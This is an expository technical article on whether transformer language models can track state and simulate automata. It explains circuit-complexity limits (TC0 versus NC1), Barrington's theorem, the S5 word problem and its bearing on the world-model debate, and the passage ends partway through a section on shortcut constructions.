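# Can language models simulate automata and track state over long sequences? What circuit complexity implies for the world-model debate

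## State, automata and the question about language models

State tracking is the task of working out the current state of a system from its starting state and a sequence of updates. Readers do it when they follow who holds which object in a story, where the pieces stand in a chess game, or what value a variable has at some line of a program. To study it in language models, researchers mostly use small artificial systems in which the right answer is always clear. In one, five people live in five rooms and keep trading rooms.

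| Event | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve |
| Ann and Cara swap rooms | Cara | Ben | Ann | Dev | Eve |
| Ben and Eve swap rooms | Cara | Eve | Ann | Dev | Ben |
| Cara and Dev swap rooms | Dev | Eve | Ann | Cara | Ben |
| Ann and Eve swap rooms | Dev | Ann | Eve | Cara | Ben |

Each step is easy on its own, but composing the steps is difficult. The last event includes no room names, so finding where Ann goes requires knowing where Eve is, which depends on an event two lines earlier.

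*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested language models on documents of this kind with up to 1,000 swaps. In a related test on rearrangements of five items, the models had to give the resulting state with no written working. A small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, was right in 296 of 299 cases after one event and in 2 of 299 after two. A 27-billion-parameter model did no better on two events (3 of 100). It typically repeated the latest event as the new state, which gives the right answer after one event but almost never after two.

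### Updates as functions

An automaton makes the notion of state exact. It has a finite set of states *Q*, a finite set of input symbols Σ, and a transition function δ that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

The notation follows *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022), which calls this object a semiautomaton and reserves "automaton" for a version that also produces outputs. Simulating the automaton at length *T* means giving the right states q_1, …, q_T for every possible input of that length, not just most of them.

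The smallest interesting automaton has two states. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) describe it as a world with a single light switch. The symbol 0 leaves the switch unchanged and 1 flips it. The input 0011 flips the switch twice, so the light ends where it began. This automaton computes parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

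Each symbol also defines a function from states to states, and most of the theory depends on this view. The symbol 0 leaves both states unchanged, while 1 sends "on" to "off" and "off" to "on". Reading a string amounts to composing these functions, so two flips give no change and three give a flip. We can therefore work out what a string does to the light without knowing whether it was on at the start.

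The rooms work the same way. The full state is one of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 arrangements of five people, and there are ten symbols, one for each pair who might swap. A smaller automaton with five states, one per person, can track who is in room 1. The symbol "Ann and Cara swap" sends Ann to Cara and Cara to Ann, and leaves the other three unchanged. If the automaton starts at Ann, the four events in the table take it to Cara, Cara, Dev and Dev. If it starts at Ben, it tracks room 2. Composing the four functions gives one function that sends Ann to Dev, Ben to Ann, Cara to Eve, Dev to Cara and Eve to Ben, which gives the whole bottom row of the table.

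Composition is associative, so consecutive events can be grouped in any way without changing the result. Events one and two together exchange Ann with Cara and Ben with Eve. Events three and four together exchange Cara with Dev and Ann with Eve. Applying the first combined function and then the second gives the same result as before, without computing the arrangement after event three. The order still matters. If events three and four had come before one and two, room 1 would have ended up with Ben instead of Dev.

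The word problem is the task of computing the combined effect of a sequence of updates, each drawn from a fixed finite set. The set must be closed under composition, meaning that doing one update and then another always has the same effect as some single update in the set. If the set also contains an update that does nothing, it is a monoid. A monoid is a group if every update can be undone by an update in the set. The two actions on the light switch form a group. A monoid that includes overwriting a variable with the value 4 is not a group, because no later update can recover the old value.

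The ten swaps are not closed, because two swaps in a row can produce a rearrangement that is not a swap. Chains of swaps can produce all 120 rearrangements, or permutations, of five objects, which form the group S5. The 60 permutations that take an even number of swaps form a smaller group inside it, A5. The word problems of S5 and A5 are the standard hard cases of state tracking, for reasons that go back to a theorem by the complexity theorist David Barrington.

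S5 is hard because it is not solvable, meaning that an automaton for it cannot be built from counters and resettable memory cells. Neither its 120 elements nor the importance of order explains the difficulty. Merrill and colleagues experimented with three groups that each have 60 elements: A5, addition modulo 60, and a combination of the even rearrangements of four objects with a counter modulo 5. Addition modulo 60 is a large version of the light switch. The order of updates matters in the combined group, as it does in A5, but the combined group is solvable and A5 is not.

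A hard automaton can look simple. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024), a paper on decision problems in which an agent sees only part of its surroundings, describes one with five states, numbered 0 to 4, and two input symbols. The symbol 0 moves every state one place round a ring of five. The symbol 1 moves states 0 to 3 one place round a ring of four and leaves state 4 alone. The sequence 1, 1, 1, 0 moves state 0 through 1, 2 and 3 to 4. It leaves state 4 in place for three steps and then moves it to 0, and it returns the other three states to where they started. The sequence therefore swaps two neighbours on the ring of five. Combining that swap with the rotation produces every permutation of five objects, so the two symbols generate the whole group S5.

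Everyday tasks can also encode S5 with suitable inputs. Merrill and colleagues give as examples a line of Python that swaps two entries of a list, a story in which Alice and Carl trade coins, and chess moves that name only a piece's starting and ending squares. The chess result depends on this notation, and they note that standard notation, which also names the piece, may make the tracking easier.

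### One pass through a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then go together through a stack of layers.

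In each layer, attention first compares the vector at each position with those at other positions, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and mixes in a weighted average of what those positions hold. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A small feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The model uses the vector at the last position in the top layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

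State tracking depends on which of these calculations must wait for others. The vectors in layer 5 depend on those in layer 4 but not on each other, so a computer can calculate all positions in a layer at the same time. A document with ten thousand swaps takes much more arithmetic than one with ten, but both go through the same number of layers, and the extra arithmetic is done in parallel. The number of sequential steps therefore depends on the number of layers, not on the length of the input. A model that carried out one swap per layer could not finish a list with more swaps than it has layers.

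A recurrent neural network has no such limit. It reads the tokens in order and updates a hidden state with the same rule each time: h_t = g(h_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the current token. An automaton's update formula has the same form. As Liu and colleagues point out, a recurrent network can simulate any automaton by holding its state in h, provided that g is rich enough to express the transition function. In the rooms example, h would only need to store five names in five slots. The drawback is that the updates must run one after another. In Vaswani and colleagues' comparison, the number of sequential operations grows in proportion to the input length for a recurrent layer but stays constant for an attention layer. Their case for attention rested partly on this difference, because training on long texts is much faster when the positions can be processed in parallel.

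The parallelism that made transformers practical to train at scale also makes state tracking difficult for them. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) conjecture that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, though they call this idea speculative. They also raise the possibility that restricting a model to shallow computation may help learning by narrowing what it can learn, but say they have no evidence for this.

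A transformer can perform more sequential steps by generating text, because it runs a new forward pass for each token, with the earlier tokens appended to its input. The number of sequential steps therefore grows with the length of the text. Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model generates and reads back before it answers. In the room example, the model might write out the full arrangement after every event. It then only has to read the previous line and make one swap to produce each new line, and the text serves the same purpose as the hidden state in a recurrent network. The mathematical question also changes, since Merrill and Sabharwal state that their proof does not cover a model that conditions on its own earlier output. Anyone who claims that "transformers cannot track state" therefore has to specify whether they mean a single forward pass or a model that may write first.

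### Circuits and what they measure

To prove results about transformers with a fixed number of layers, researchers compare them with Boolean circuits. A circuit passes a fixed number of input bits through gates, with no loops, to an output. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the time the circuit needs if every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready. Since each circuit handles only one input length, a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each length *n*, and researchers study how size and depth grow with *n*. They usually also require the family to be uniform, meaning that a single simple program can write out every circuit in it. Without this condition, a family could have answers built into it that no program can compute.

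Three classes of problems matter for state tracking. In all of them the size may grow only as a polynomial in *n*.

**AC0** contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. One such problem is finding the current value of a yes/no variable after a long series of overwrites. The value is "yes" if some position writes "yes" and no later position writes anything. For each position, an OR gate checks whether a later write exists, a NOT gate reverses the result, and an AND gate combines that with whether the position writes "yes". A final OR gate combines the results for all positions. The circuit gets wider as the input grows, but its depth stays the same. Another example, from the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), is checking that brackets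 match when they are nested no deeper than a fixed limit.

**TC0** adds majority gates, which output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1. With some constant inputs as padding, such a gate can test whether at least *k* of *n* bits are 1, for any *k*. A TC0 circuit can therefore compute parity by testing, for every odd *k*, whether at least *k* but not at least *k* + 1 bits are 1, and joining the results with an OR. Without majority gates, constant-depth circuits of polynomial size provably cannot compute parity. TC0 is a fairly powerful class that also includes sorting and the multiplication and division of whole numbers.

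**NC1** allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of *n*, but every gate has at most two inputs. The S5 word problem is the standard example. Seven bits can encode any of the 120 permutations, and a small circuit of fixed size can compose two of them. Because composition is associative, the circuit can compose the updates in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million.

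Each class contains the one before it. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because parity is in TC0 but not in AC0. Whether TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1 is unknown, although most complexity theorists believe that it is. The S5 word problem is complete for NC1, so a TC0 circuit family that solved it would yield one for every problem in NC1. If the two classes differ, the S5 word problem is therefore not in TC0.

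Circuit complexity applies to transformers because they resemble circuits of constant depth. They have a fixed number of layers, and attention lets one position gather information from all the others in one step, much as a majority gate does. Merrill and Sabharwal used this resemblance to prove that transformers are in TC0, under an assumption about how precise their internal numbers are.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ties the classes to things that programmers do with variables:

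| Kind of update | Example | Smallest of the three classes that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | x is the constant 4 | AC0 |
| Overwrite | x was 4 and is now 2 | AC0 |
| Change a value using the old value | add 5 to x, on numbers that wrap around | TC0 |
| Move values between variables | x and y exchange values | NC1 |

The last row is the hard case only when there are at least five variables to rearrange. With only two, the system is equivalent to the light switch. The paper's main criticism of earlier work is that researchers have concentrated on S5 and neglected the easier kinds, which may be closer to the problems language models are given in practice.

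These results are asymptotic, so they describe what happens as the input length grows without limit, not what happens at any particular length. "S5 is not in TC0" means that no fixed depth is enough for every *n* if the size stays polynomial. It does not mean that a given transformer must fail on 1,000 swaps, or on 100,000. If each round of pairing took only a layer or two, a few dozen layers would be enough for the ten rounds that 1,000 swaps take. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their own results are asymptotic and concern exact solutions.

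Lee's two-event failures cannot confirm the theory, which concerns how the required computation grows with sequence length. The results of composing any two permutations of five items fit in a table of 120 × 120 entries, which takes a fixed amount of memory. Something else caused those failures, and Lee acknowledges that the bound does not establish the cause of errors on finite inputs.

Every real model has a maximum input length, but Strobl and colleagues defend studying unbounded lengths because, with a fixed maximum, every problem becomes a finite list and the differences between the classes vanish. They also observe that the maximum keeps rising. Their example was GPT-4 Turbo, with 128,000 tokens, and Lee's longest inputs three years later had 262,140. Strobl and colleagues further argue that theoretical limits already show up at modest lengths, citing experiments in which transformers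 failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. This argument is weaker than it looks, because parity is in TC0 and Liu and colleagues show that a single transformer layer can compute it. The circuit classes describe only what a network can express, which is different from what training will find.

### The dispute over world models

These technicalities matter outside complexity theory because of an older disagreement about what language models do. The lecture *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) illustrates it with a short story given to GPT-3. Janet wants to buy Jack a top, and Penny tells her not to, because he already has one. The model continued with Janet announcing that she would get Jack a top. The continuation stays on topic and the right person speaks next, but it doesn't reflect the fact that the story has just established. Andreas adds that later models get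 this example right. One view is that such a model has learned only the surface regularities of text, meaning which words tend to follow which. The other is that it builds a representation of the situation described, a world model, and that each sentence updates this representation much as a symbol updates an automaton's state.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the best-known sceptical argument, that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported that the state of the things a text describes, such as the contents of beakers, can be recovered from a model's internal activations. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) criticizes the habit of treating language models as tables of string statistics, because neural networks can in principle implement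 rich generative systems. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still calls the debate central to the field, and describes transformers as able to internalize things like game states but fragile when the structure of a task changes. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, put the question in a form that experiments can address, asking whether a model simulates the world step by step, approximates the state with a collection of heuristics, or only appears to track it.

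If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer can, in a single pass, keep an exact and up-to-date model of every finite world for stories of every length, and anyone who claims that much for world models is wrong. This gives the sceptics only limited support, because many worlds are solvable, stories end, and the class in which the proofs place transformers includes sorting and long division, which take much more than knowing which words tend to follow which. Bender and Koller's argument is unaffected, because it concerns what a system can learn from text alone. It would still apply to a network that had learned only from text and tracked the five rooms without error.

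## What the impossibility results prove and what they assume

The claim that no transformer can track every finite world in a single pass rests on two theorems and a conjecture. The theorems are that transformers are in TC0 and that the S5 word problem is complete for NC1, and the conjecture is that TC0 and NC1 differ.

### From transformer to circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal prove the first theorem assuming log precision: for an input of *n* tokens, the vector at each position can hold at most *c* log *n* bits, where *c* is a constant. That is enough to store the number of any position in the input, but not to store all of a long input, which would take a number of bits proportional to *n*.

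Under this assumption, a polynomial-size circuit of depth three can perform any local calculation. A string of *c* log *n* bits has only 2^(*c* log *n*) = *n*^*c* possible values, so a table with one row listing the output for each value has polynomial size. To implement the table, the circuit uses NOT gates to negate input bits, one AND gate per row to check whether the input matches that row, and one OR gate per output bit to combine the results for the rows in which that bit is 1.

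An attention head as a whole does not fit in a table of this kind, because it depends on all *n* positions. Write h_i for the vector at position *i*, and s(h_i, h_j) for the score that decides how much weight position *i* gives to position *j*. The head computes

a_i = Σ_j [s(h_i, h_j) / Z_i] · h_j, where Z_i = Σ_j s(h_i, h_j)

Each score depends on only two vectors, so a table can supply it. Only the two sums run over the whole input. If *D* is the depth of a circuit that adds *n* numbers, one layer of the transformer takes five stages:

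| Stage | What the circuit does, at all positions at once | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Looks up s(h_i, h_j) for every pair of positions | 3 |
| Normalize | Adds the *n* scores to get Z_i | *D* |
| Weight | Looks up each h_j multiplied by its share of the total | 3 |
| Mix | Adds the *n* weighted vectors | *D* |
| Feedforward | Looks up the new vector from the heads' outputs and the old vector | 3 |

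Turning the tokens into vectors at the start takes another table of depth three. A transformer with *L* layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2*D*)*L*. For 32 layers, the depth is 291 + 64*D*, which stays the same as the input gets longer, provided that *D* does not grow.

Adding *n* numbers is a standard example of a problem in TC0. The proof needs majority gates for these sums, because the last bit of a sum of *n* bits is their parity, which AC0 circuits cannot compute. Merrill and Sabharwal also have to handle rounding, since the exact sum of many floating-point numbers can need more bits than the model has. They convert the numbers to integers, add those exactly and truncate the result to the model's precision. This step also depends on log precision. A floating-point number stores an exponent, so the matching integer can be exponentially longer than the number itself.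 Its length stays polynomial in *n* only because log precision limits the exponent to so few bits.

The basic version of the proof treats the scoring function and the feedforward network as arbitrary functions of the available bits, each written out as a table, so changing the design of either would not avoid the bound. The proof establishes that the depth does not grow with *n*, and the tables are only a device for showing this. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, so its table would have 2^65,536 rows, which is "polynomial in *n*" only with an extremely large exponent.

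Merrill and Sabharwal also prove a uniform version, in which a program with logarithmic memory can print all the circuits. This makes the final conclusion somewhat stronger, because it then depends only on the uniform versions of TC0 and NC1 being different.

### Barrington's construction

Barrington's theorem, from 1986, explains why tracking five objects through a sequence of shuffles is as hard as evaluating any circuit of logarithmic depth, by showing that a sequence of permutations can carry out logical operations. The identity permutation, which moves nothing, stands for "false", and a permutation that moves all five objects round in one cycle stands for "true".

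The notation (1 2 3 4 5) means that 1 goes to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 back to 1. Let *g* = (1 2 3 4 5) and *h* = (1 3 5 4 2), and let *g*⁻¹ and *h*⁻¹ be the permutations that undo them. Composing from left to right, apply *g*, *h*, *g*⁻¹ and *h*⁻¹ in turn:

| Start | After *g* | After *h* | After *g*⁻¹ | After *h*⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
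| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Together, the four updates send 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1, so *g h g*⁻¹ *h*⁻¹ = (1 3 2 5 4), which is again a cycle through all five objects. If the order of the updates did not matter, *g* would have cancelled *g*⁻¹ and *h* would have cancelled *h*⁻¹.

Now let two bits *x* and *y* decide which of the four permutations to apply:

1. If *x* = 1, apply *g*; otherwise do nothing.
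2. If *y* = 1, apply *h*; otherwise do nothing.
3. If *x* = 1, apply *g*⁻¹; otherwise do nothing.
4. If *y* = 1, apply *h*⁻¹; otherwise do nothing.

When *x* = 0, only *h* and *h*⁻¹ can remain, and they cancel. When *y* = 0, *g* and *g*⁻¹ cancel in the same way. The product is (1 3 2 5 4) when both bits are 1 and the identity otherwise, so the four instructions compute *x* AND *y*.

In larger formulas, the inputs of one gate can come from other gates, as in (*x* AND *y*) AND *z*. The outer gate needs a list of instructions that yields *g* when *x* AND *y* is true and the identity otherwise. The list above yields (1 3 2 5 4) instead of *g*, but swapping the names 2 and 3, and the names 4 and 5, in every instruction changes the product to (1 2 3 4 5). Renaming objects can turn any five-cycle into any other without adding instructions. Reversing the renamed list and inverting each entry gives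 a second list, which yields *g*⁻¹ when *x* AND *y* is true and the identity otherwise. The outer gate uses each of these two lists once and *z* twice, for 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10 instructions.

NOT doesn't make the list of instructions any longer. If a list yields the cycle *σ* for "true" and the identity for "false", appending *σ*⁻¹ changes the product to the identity for "true" and *σ*⁻¹ for "false". This swaps the roles of the two values, and the extra permutation can be merged into the last instruction. OR can be built from AND and NOT, because *x* OR *y* is the same as NOT (NOT *x* AND NOT *y*).

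The length of the list depends on the depth of the formula. A single bit takes one instruction, and each AND or OR gate uses the list for each of its two inputs twice. Each level of depth therefore makes the list at most four times as long, so a formula of depth *d* needs at most 4^*d* instructions. Circuits in NC1 unfold into formulas of the same depth, which is at most *k* log *n* for some constant *k*. The list then has at most 4^(*k* log *n*) = *n*^(2*k*) instructions, which is polynomial in *n*, as the theorem requires.

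Each entry depends on one input bit, so a circuit can write out the whole list with almost no depth. A circuit for the S5 word problem can then check whether the product of the list is the identity. A TC0 solution for S5 would therefore yield one for every problem in NC1. The same holds for A5, because a cycle through five objects takes an even number of swaps, so every permutation in the construction is even.

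The construction also shows why the group must be non-solvable. With addition modulo 60, *g h g*⁻¹ *h*⁻¹ is always the identity, so "true" and "false" give the same result after a single AND. With the even rearrangements of four objects, the first AND can work, but its possible results all belong to a set of four permutations that can be applied in any order with the same effect, so at the next level of nesting every result is the identity. In every solvable group, the method stops working after a fixed number of levels. In S5 and A5, each AND produces another five-cycle, so the nesting can be as deep as the formula requires.

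### The unproved step

Together, the two theorems imply that if a fixed-depth, log-precision transformer solved the S5 word problem at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be equal. Whether they are equal is an old question on which there has been little progress. Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues write in *Theory of Neural Language Models*, a report on a 2025 seminar, that AC0 is strictly smaller than ACC, the class that adds gates for counting modulo a fixed number. They add that nobody has shown that ACC is smaller than TC0, or that TC0 is smaller than NC1. Merrill and colleagues note that no one has proved unconditionally that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. Their abstract describes models as "provably unable" to track chess moves or evaluate code, which is true only if TC0 and NC1 differ, as conjectured.

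Automata are a relevant test case for the conjecture because of known results about regular languages, which are the sets of strings that an automaton can recognize. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (Göller and Manuel, 2026) collects these results. Every regular language is either in ACC or complete for NC1, and if TC0 and NC1 differ, some regular language is in NC1 but not in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using transformers as a quick test of such conjectures. If a transformer generalized perfectly to harder instances of a problem thought to lie outside TC0, that would be an empirical hint that the problem is in TC0.

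If TC0 and NC1 were equal, the argument about state tracking would fail. Barcelo and colleagues report that transformers whose input ends in polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0, so such a transformer could solve S5 in one pass. Some other limits would still hold. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal's result that transformers cannot solve systems of linear equations exactly needs only the weaker conjecture that TC0 does not contain every problem solvable in polynomial time.

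### From S5 to other automata, chess, code and stories

Liu and colleagues extend the limit from S5 to every non-solvable automaton. They prove (Theorem 4) that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with O(log *T*) bits of precision, depth independent of *T* and width polynomial in *T* can simulate such an automaton at length *T* for sufficiently large *T*. The proof combines the same two theorems. The functions that a non-solvable automaton's input strings produce contain a non-solvable group, and Barrington's construction works in any such group. Replacing each permutation with a short, fixed string of input symbols then completes the proof.

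Adding other kinds of update to a hard automaton therefore doesn't make it easier to simulate. If the five people who trade rooms could also be ordered back to their original rooms, each order would erase the effect of all earlier trades. But a model that handled all inputs would still have to handle long ones that contain no such order.

Two details in Liu and colleagues' paper can mislead. The appendix restates the theorem for fixed precision, but the proof there uses O(log *T*) bits, as the main text does. The paper also gives 60 as the number of states in the smallest non-solvable automaton. A5 has 60 elements, but the automaton that tracks room 1 is non-solvable and has only five states. Five is the minimum, because all groups of permutations on four or fewer objects are solvable.

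Merrill and colleagues extend the result to chess by a reduction, which translates S5 problems into chess problems. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8 to e8. Each move is written as only its starting and ending squares. To exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, Black moves a8 to a7, c8 to c6, a7 to c7, c6 to a6, c7 to c8, and a6 to a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. After these twelve moves, the two black pieces have changed places and every other piece is where it started. Any permutation of five pieces takes at most four such exchanges, or 48 moves. The rook is on a8 at the end exactly when the first object has returned to its place.

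The starting position can occur in a real game, and the moves are legal except that they ignore the rule about draws by repetition. If each move also named the piece, a model could find the rook from the last rook move without following the exchanges.

For code and stories, Merrill and colleagues only sketch the reductions. The code example starts with a list of four zeros and a one, followed by lines that each swap two entries. In the story, five people each have a coin, all dimes except Carl's, and pairs of people trade, so tracking Carl's coin means following one object through a series of swaps. Difficulty again depends on the wording. Merrill and colleagues point out that the coin story is complete for NC1, but the format of an earlier entity-tracking test by Kim and Schuster (2023) is not. A story that names the odd coin each time it changes hands would be easy, because the last trade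 that mentions it shows who has it.

These reductions show that chess, code and stories contain inputs as hard as S5, but not how common such inputs are. Chess games very rarely contain long runs of unmarked pieces swapping places, and most stories name the things that matter in them.

### Limits that need no conjecture

Some limits on transformers hold whether or not TC0 equals NC1, but they concern weaker models or different tasks. The earliest comes from Hahn (2020), who studied hard attention, in which a head picks the single position with the highest score instead of averaging over many. Such a model doesn't sum over the input, so simulating it doesn't require majority gates. As Merrill and Sabharwal summarize this line of work, these transformers can solve only problems in AC0, which excludes parity. It also excludes S5, because tracking a sequence in which each step either applies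 one particular swap or changes nothing is equivalent to computing parity. Since these models already fail at parity, their limits don't explain what makes S5 harder than simpler automata such as parity.

Hahn's second result covers the ordinary kind of attention, which averages. As Barcelo and colleagues describe it, the result assumes that the numbers encoding positions are bounded and that the model's other functions have a fixed limit on how steep they can be. Changing one of *n* input symbols then changes the output by at most order 1/*n*. Flipping one bit always changes the parity, so the outputs for "odd" and "even" come arbitrarily close together as inputs get longer. Under these conditions, a model that must keep a minimum gap between its answers can solve only trivial problems.

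Liu and colleagues compute parity with one transformer layer, which doesn't contradict Hahn's result because their construction falls outside its conditions. Attention computes the share of 1s in the input, and a feedforward network that grows with the input length distinguishes shares that differ by as little as 1/*T*. Barcelo and colleagues remark that many of the variants in the literature can be seen as ways around Hahn's result. The result indicates that fine distinctions on long inputs need steep functions, which is a different obstacle from a lack of depth.

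A later approach measures how much information attention can carry. It uses communication complexity, which studies how many bits several parties must exchange to compute something when each holds only part of the input. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an early result by Peng and colleagues (2024), that a single transformer layer cannot reliably compose functions once their domains are large enough. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first unconditional limit for models with several layers in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, as in most language models.

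The task Chen and colleagues use is a chain of lookups in *L* tables, which the prompt lists in reverse order of use. The result of each lookup, together with part of a query at the end of the prompt, gives the row to read in the next table. Because the query comes last, the model's processing of the earlier parts of the prompt can't depend on which rows will matter. Chen and colleagues treat each part of the prompt as a player and each layer as a round, in which later players question earlier ones and receive short answers. The earlier players don't remember the questions. The proof finds a large set of possible early tables that produce the same messages in every round but have different correct answers, so the model must be wrong on some of them.

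With *H* attention heads of dimension *d* and numbers of *p* bits, an *L*-layer model cannot do the task whenever

*H* · *d* · *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*))

An (*L* + 1)-layer model can do the same task with very few parameters, and so can a single-layer model that writes out the *L* intermediate results. The theorem is therefore the first to prove, without assuming any conjecture, that intermediate text adds computing power.

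The bound applies only to prompts far longer than any practical length. For a two-layer model with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, *H* · *d* · *p* is 65,536, and the condition holds only for prompts of at least 2^4,096 tokens. The theorem establishes a difference in principle between *L* and *L* + 1 layers but does not predict how any existing model will behave.

It also does not settle the question about automata. In Chen and colleagues' task, the tables grow with the prompt while the number of lookups stays fixed. In the S5 word problem, the number of updates grows but the state never takes more than seven bits, so arguments about communication are poorly suited to it. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) shows that, for an idealized class of transformers, a message of length logarithmic in the input can carry all the information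 about the first half of the input that is needed to process the second half. Such a model cannot check whether two long halves are identical, because that would require a message as long as one half. Seven bits are enough to track the five rooms, so the limit on message length does not rule out that task.

Proving the S5 limit unconditionally would probably require a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Liu and colleagues describe the question of whether constant depth is enough for non-solvable automata as equivalent to whether TC0 equals NC1. Chen and colleagues show that proving their own kind of bound for encoders, which are transformers whose positions can also attend to later ones, faces a comparable barrier. Their proof for language models avoids this barrier only because positions in those models cannot attend to later ones.

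### What each assumption does

The conditional limit on state tracking depends on several assumptions besides the conjecture, each of which rules out a way a transformer could otherwise succeed.

Fixed depth is the most important assumption. If the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length, transformers can simulate every automaton. Barcelo and colleagues report that transformers can also recognize every regular language by running the same layers repeatedly, so the added layers don't need new weights. A published model has a set number of layers, so these results don't help it at unlimited lengths. But each additional block of layers could in principle double the length a model can handle, so the limit is much less strict than the word "impossible" suggests.

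The same assumption includes running the model in a single pass. Running it two or ten times, with each output fed into the next run, does not get around the limit. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that any constant number of passes still amounts to a constant-depth circuit. The number of passes has to grow with the input, as it can when a model writes out a chain of thought. Appending blank tokens does not have this effect, because the model processes them in parallel, which adds width but not depth.

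Log precision is a compromise between unlimited and constant precision. With unlimited precision, one number could encode the whole input, and a sufficiently powerful feedforward network could then do all the work in one step. Merrill and Sabharwal mention earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything a computer can, which relied on infinite precision and arbitrarily powerful feedforward networks. With constant precision, He and colleagues place transformers in AC0, which does not include even parity. Real models do store their numbers in a constant number of bits, but Merrill and colleagues argue against assuming constant precision because such a model cannot spread its attention evenly over a very long input, since the weight 1/*n* eventually becomes too small to store. Log precision lets the model keep counting as inputs grow without allowing a long computation to be packed into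 one number. The S5 state fits easily into log precision, so the obstacle to tracking it is not a lack of memory.

If its width were unlimited, a transformer of constant depth could memorize the answer to every sequence. With ten possible swaps, there are 10^100 sequences of 100 events. Liu and colleagues also consider using √*T* layers, each of which handles a block of √*T* updates. For 100 events, that means ten layers with about 10^10 cases each, unless the network uses the automaton's structure. Limiting width to a polynomial in the sequence length rules out both approaches. This limit is generous, because a real model's width does not grow with its input. Merrill and Sabharwal's version is stricter and limits the whole vector to a logarithmic number of bits.

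The theorem concerns whether a model can be right at all lengths, so it does not apply to any particular model. If TC0 and NC1 differ, as conjectured, every fixed depth eventually fails, but the conjecture does not give the length at which this happens. Predicting how a given model will do at a given length requires experiments or a much sharper theorem about circuits of a specific size.

Finally, the limit concerns the worst case. A model fails the requirement if it gets even one input of some length wrong, so the theorem is compatible with a transformer that is almost always right. He and colleagues state explicitly that when a task is hard only in the worst case, a shallow circuit can be right on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs. They treat hardness on random inputs as a separate, stronger property, which they attribute to A5 based on a result by Miles and Viola (2013).

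## What a shallow transformer can compute

The impossibility results apply to fixed-depth transformers simulating non-solvable automata. In other cases, a transformer can use what Liu and colleagues call a shortcut, which simulates an automaton exactly with far fewer layers than state updates. Every automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Every solvable automaton also has one whose depth stays constant, although it may be very wide.

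### Composing updates in pairs

The logarithmic solution for the five rooms is an associative scan. Its middle layers store functions from states to states rather than arrangements. Each function gives the effect of a block of consecutive swaps on a room, regardless of who was in it before the block began.

Suppose we follow the four swaps in the opening example with four more: Ben with Dev, Ann with Cara, Dev with Eve, and Ben with Cara. Three rounds are enough to combine all eight. Each row below shows who replaces whom over a block of events.

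| Round | Events | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | Cara | Eve | Ann | Dev | Ben |
| 1 | 3–4 | Eve | Ben | Dev | Cara | Ann |
| 1 | 5–6 | Cara | Dev | Ann | Ben | Eve |
| 1 | 7–8 | Ann | Cara | Ben | Eve | Dev |
| 2 | 1–4 | Dev | Ann | Eve | Cara | Ben |
| 2 | 5–8 | Ben | Eve | Ann | Cara | Dev |
| 3 | 1–8 | Cara | Ben | Dev | Ann | Eve |

From the second round on, each entry takes two lookups. Events 1–4 replace Ann with Dev, and events 5–8 replace Dev with Cara, so all eight together replace Ann with Cara. Ann started in room 1, so Cara ends up there. The row for events 5–8 does not depend on events 1–4, so the model can compute both rows in the same round.

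A full simulation has to give the state after every event, not only after the last. So in Liu and colleagues' construction, every position combines its own function with the function one position back in the first layer, two back in the second and four back in the third. After three layers, position 8 holds the combined function for events 1 to 8. Positions nearer the start have too few events before them, so they also use blank positions placed before the text. Each blank position holds the function that sends every state to the starting state.

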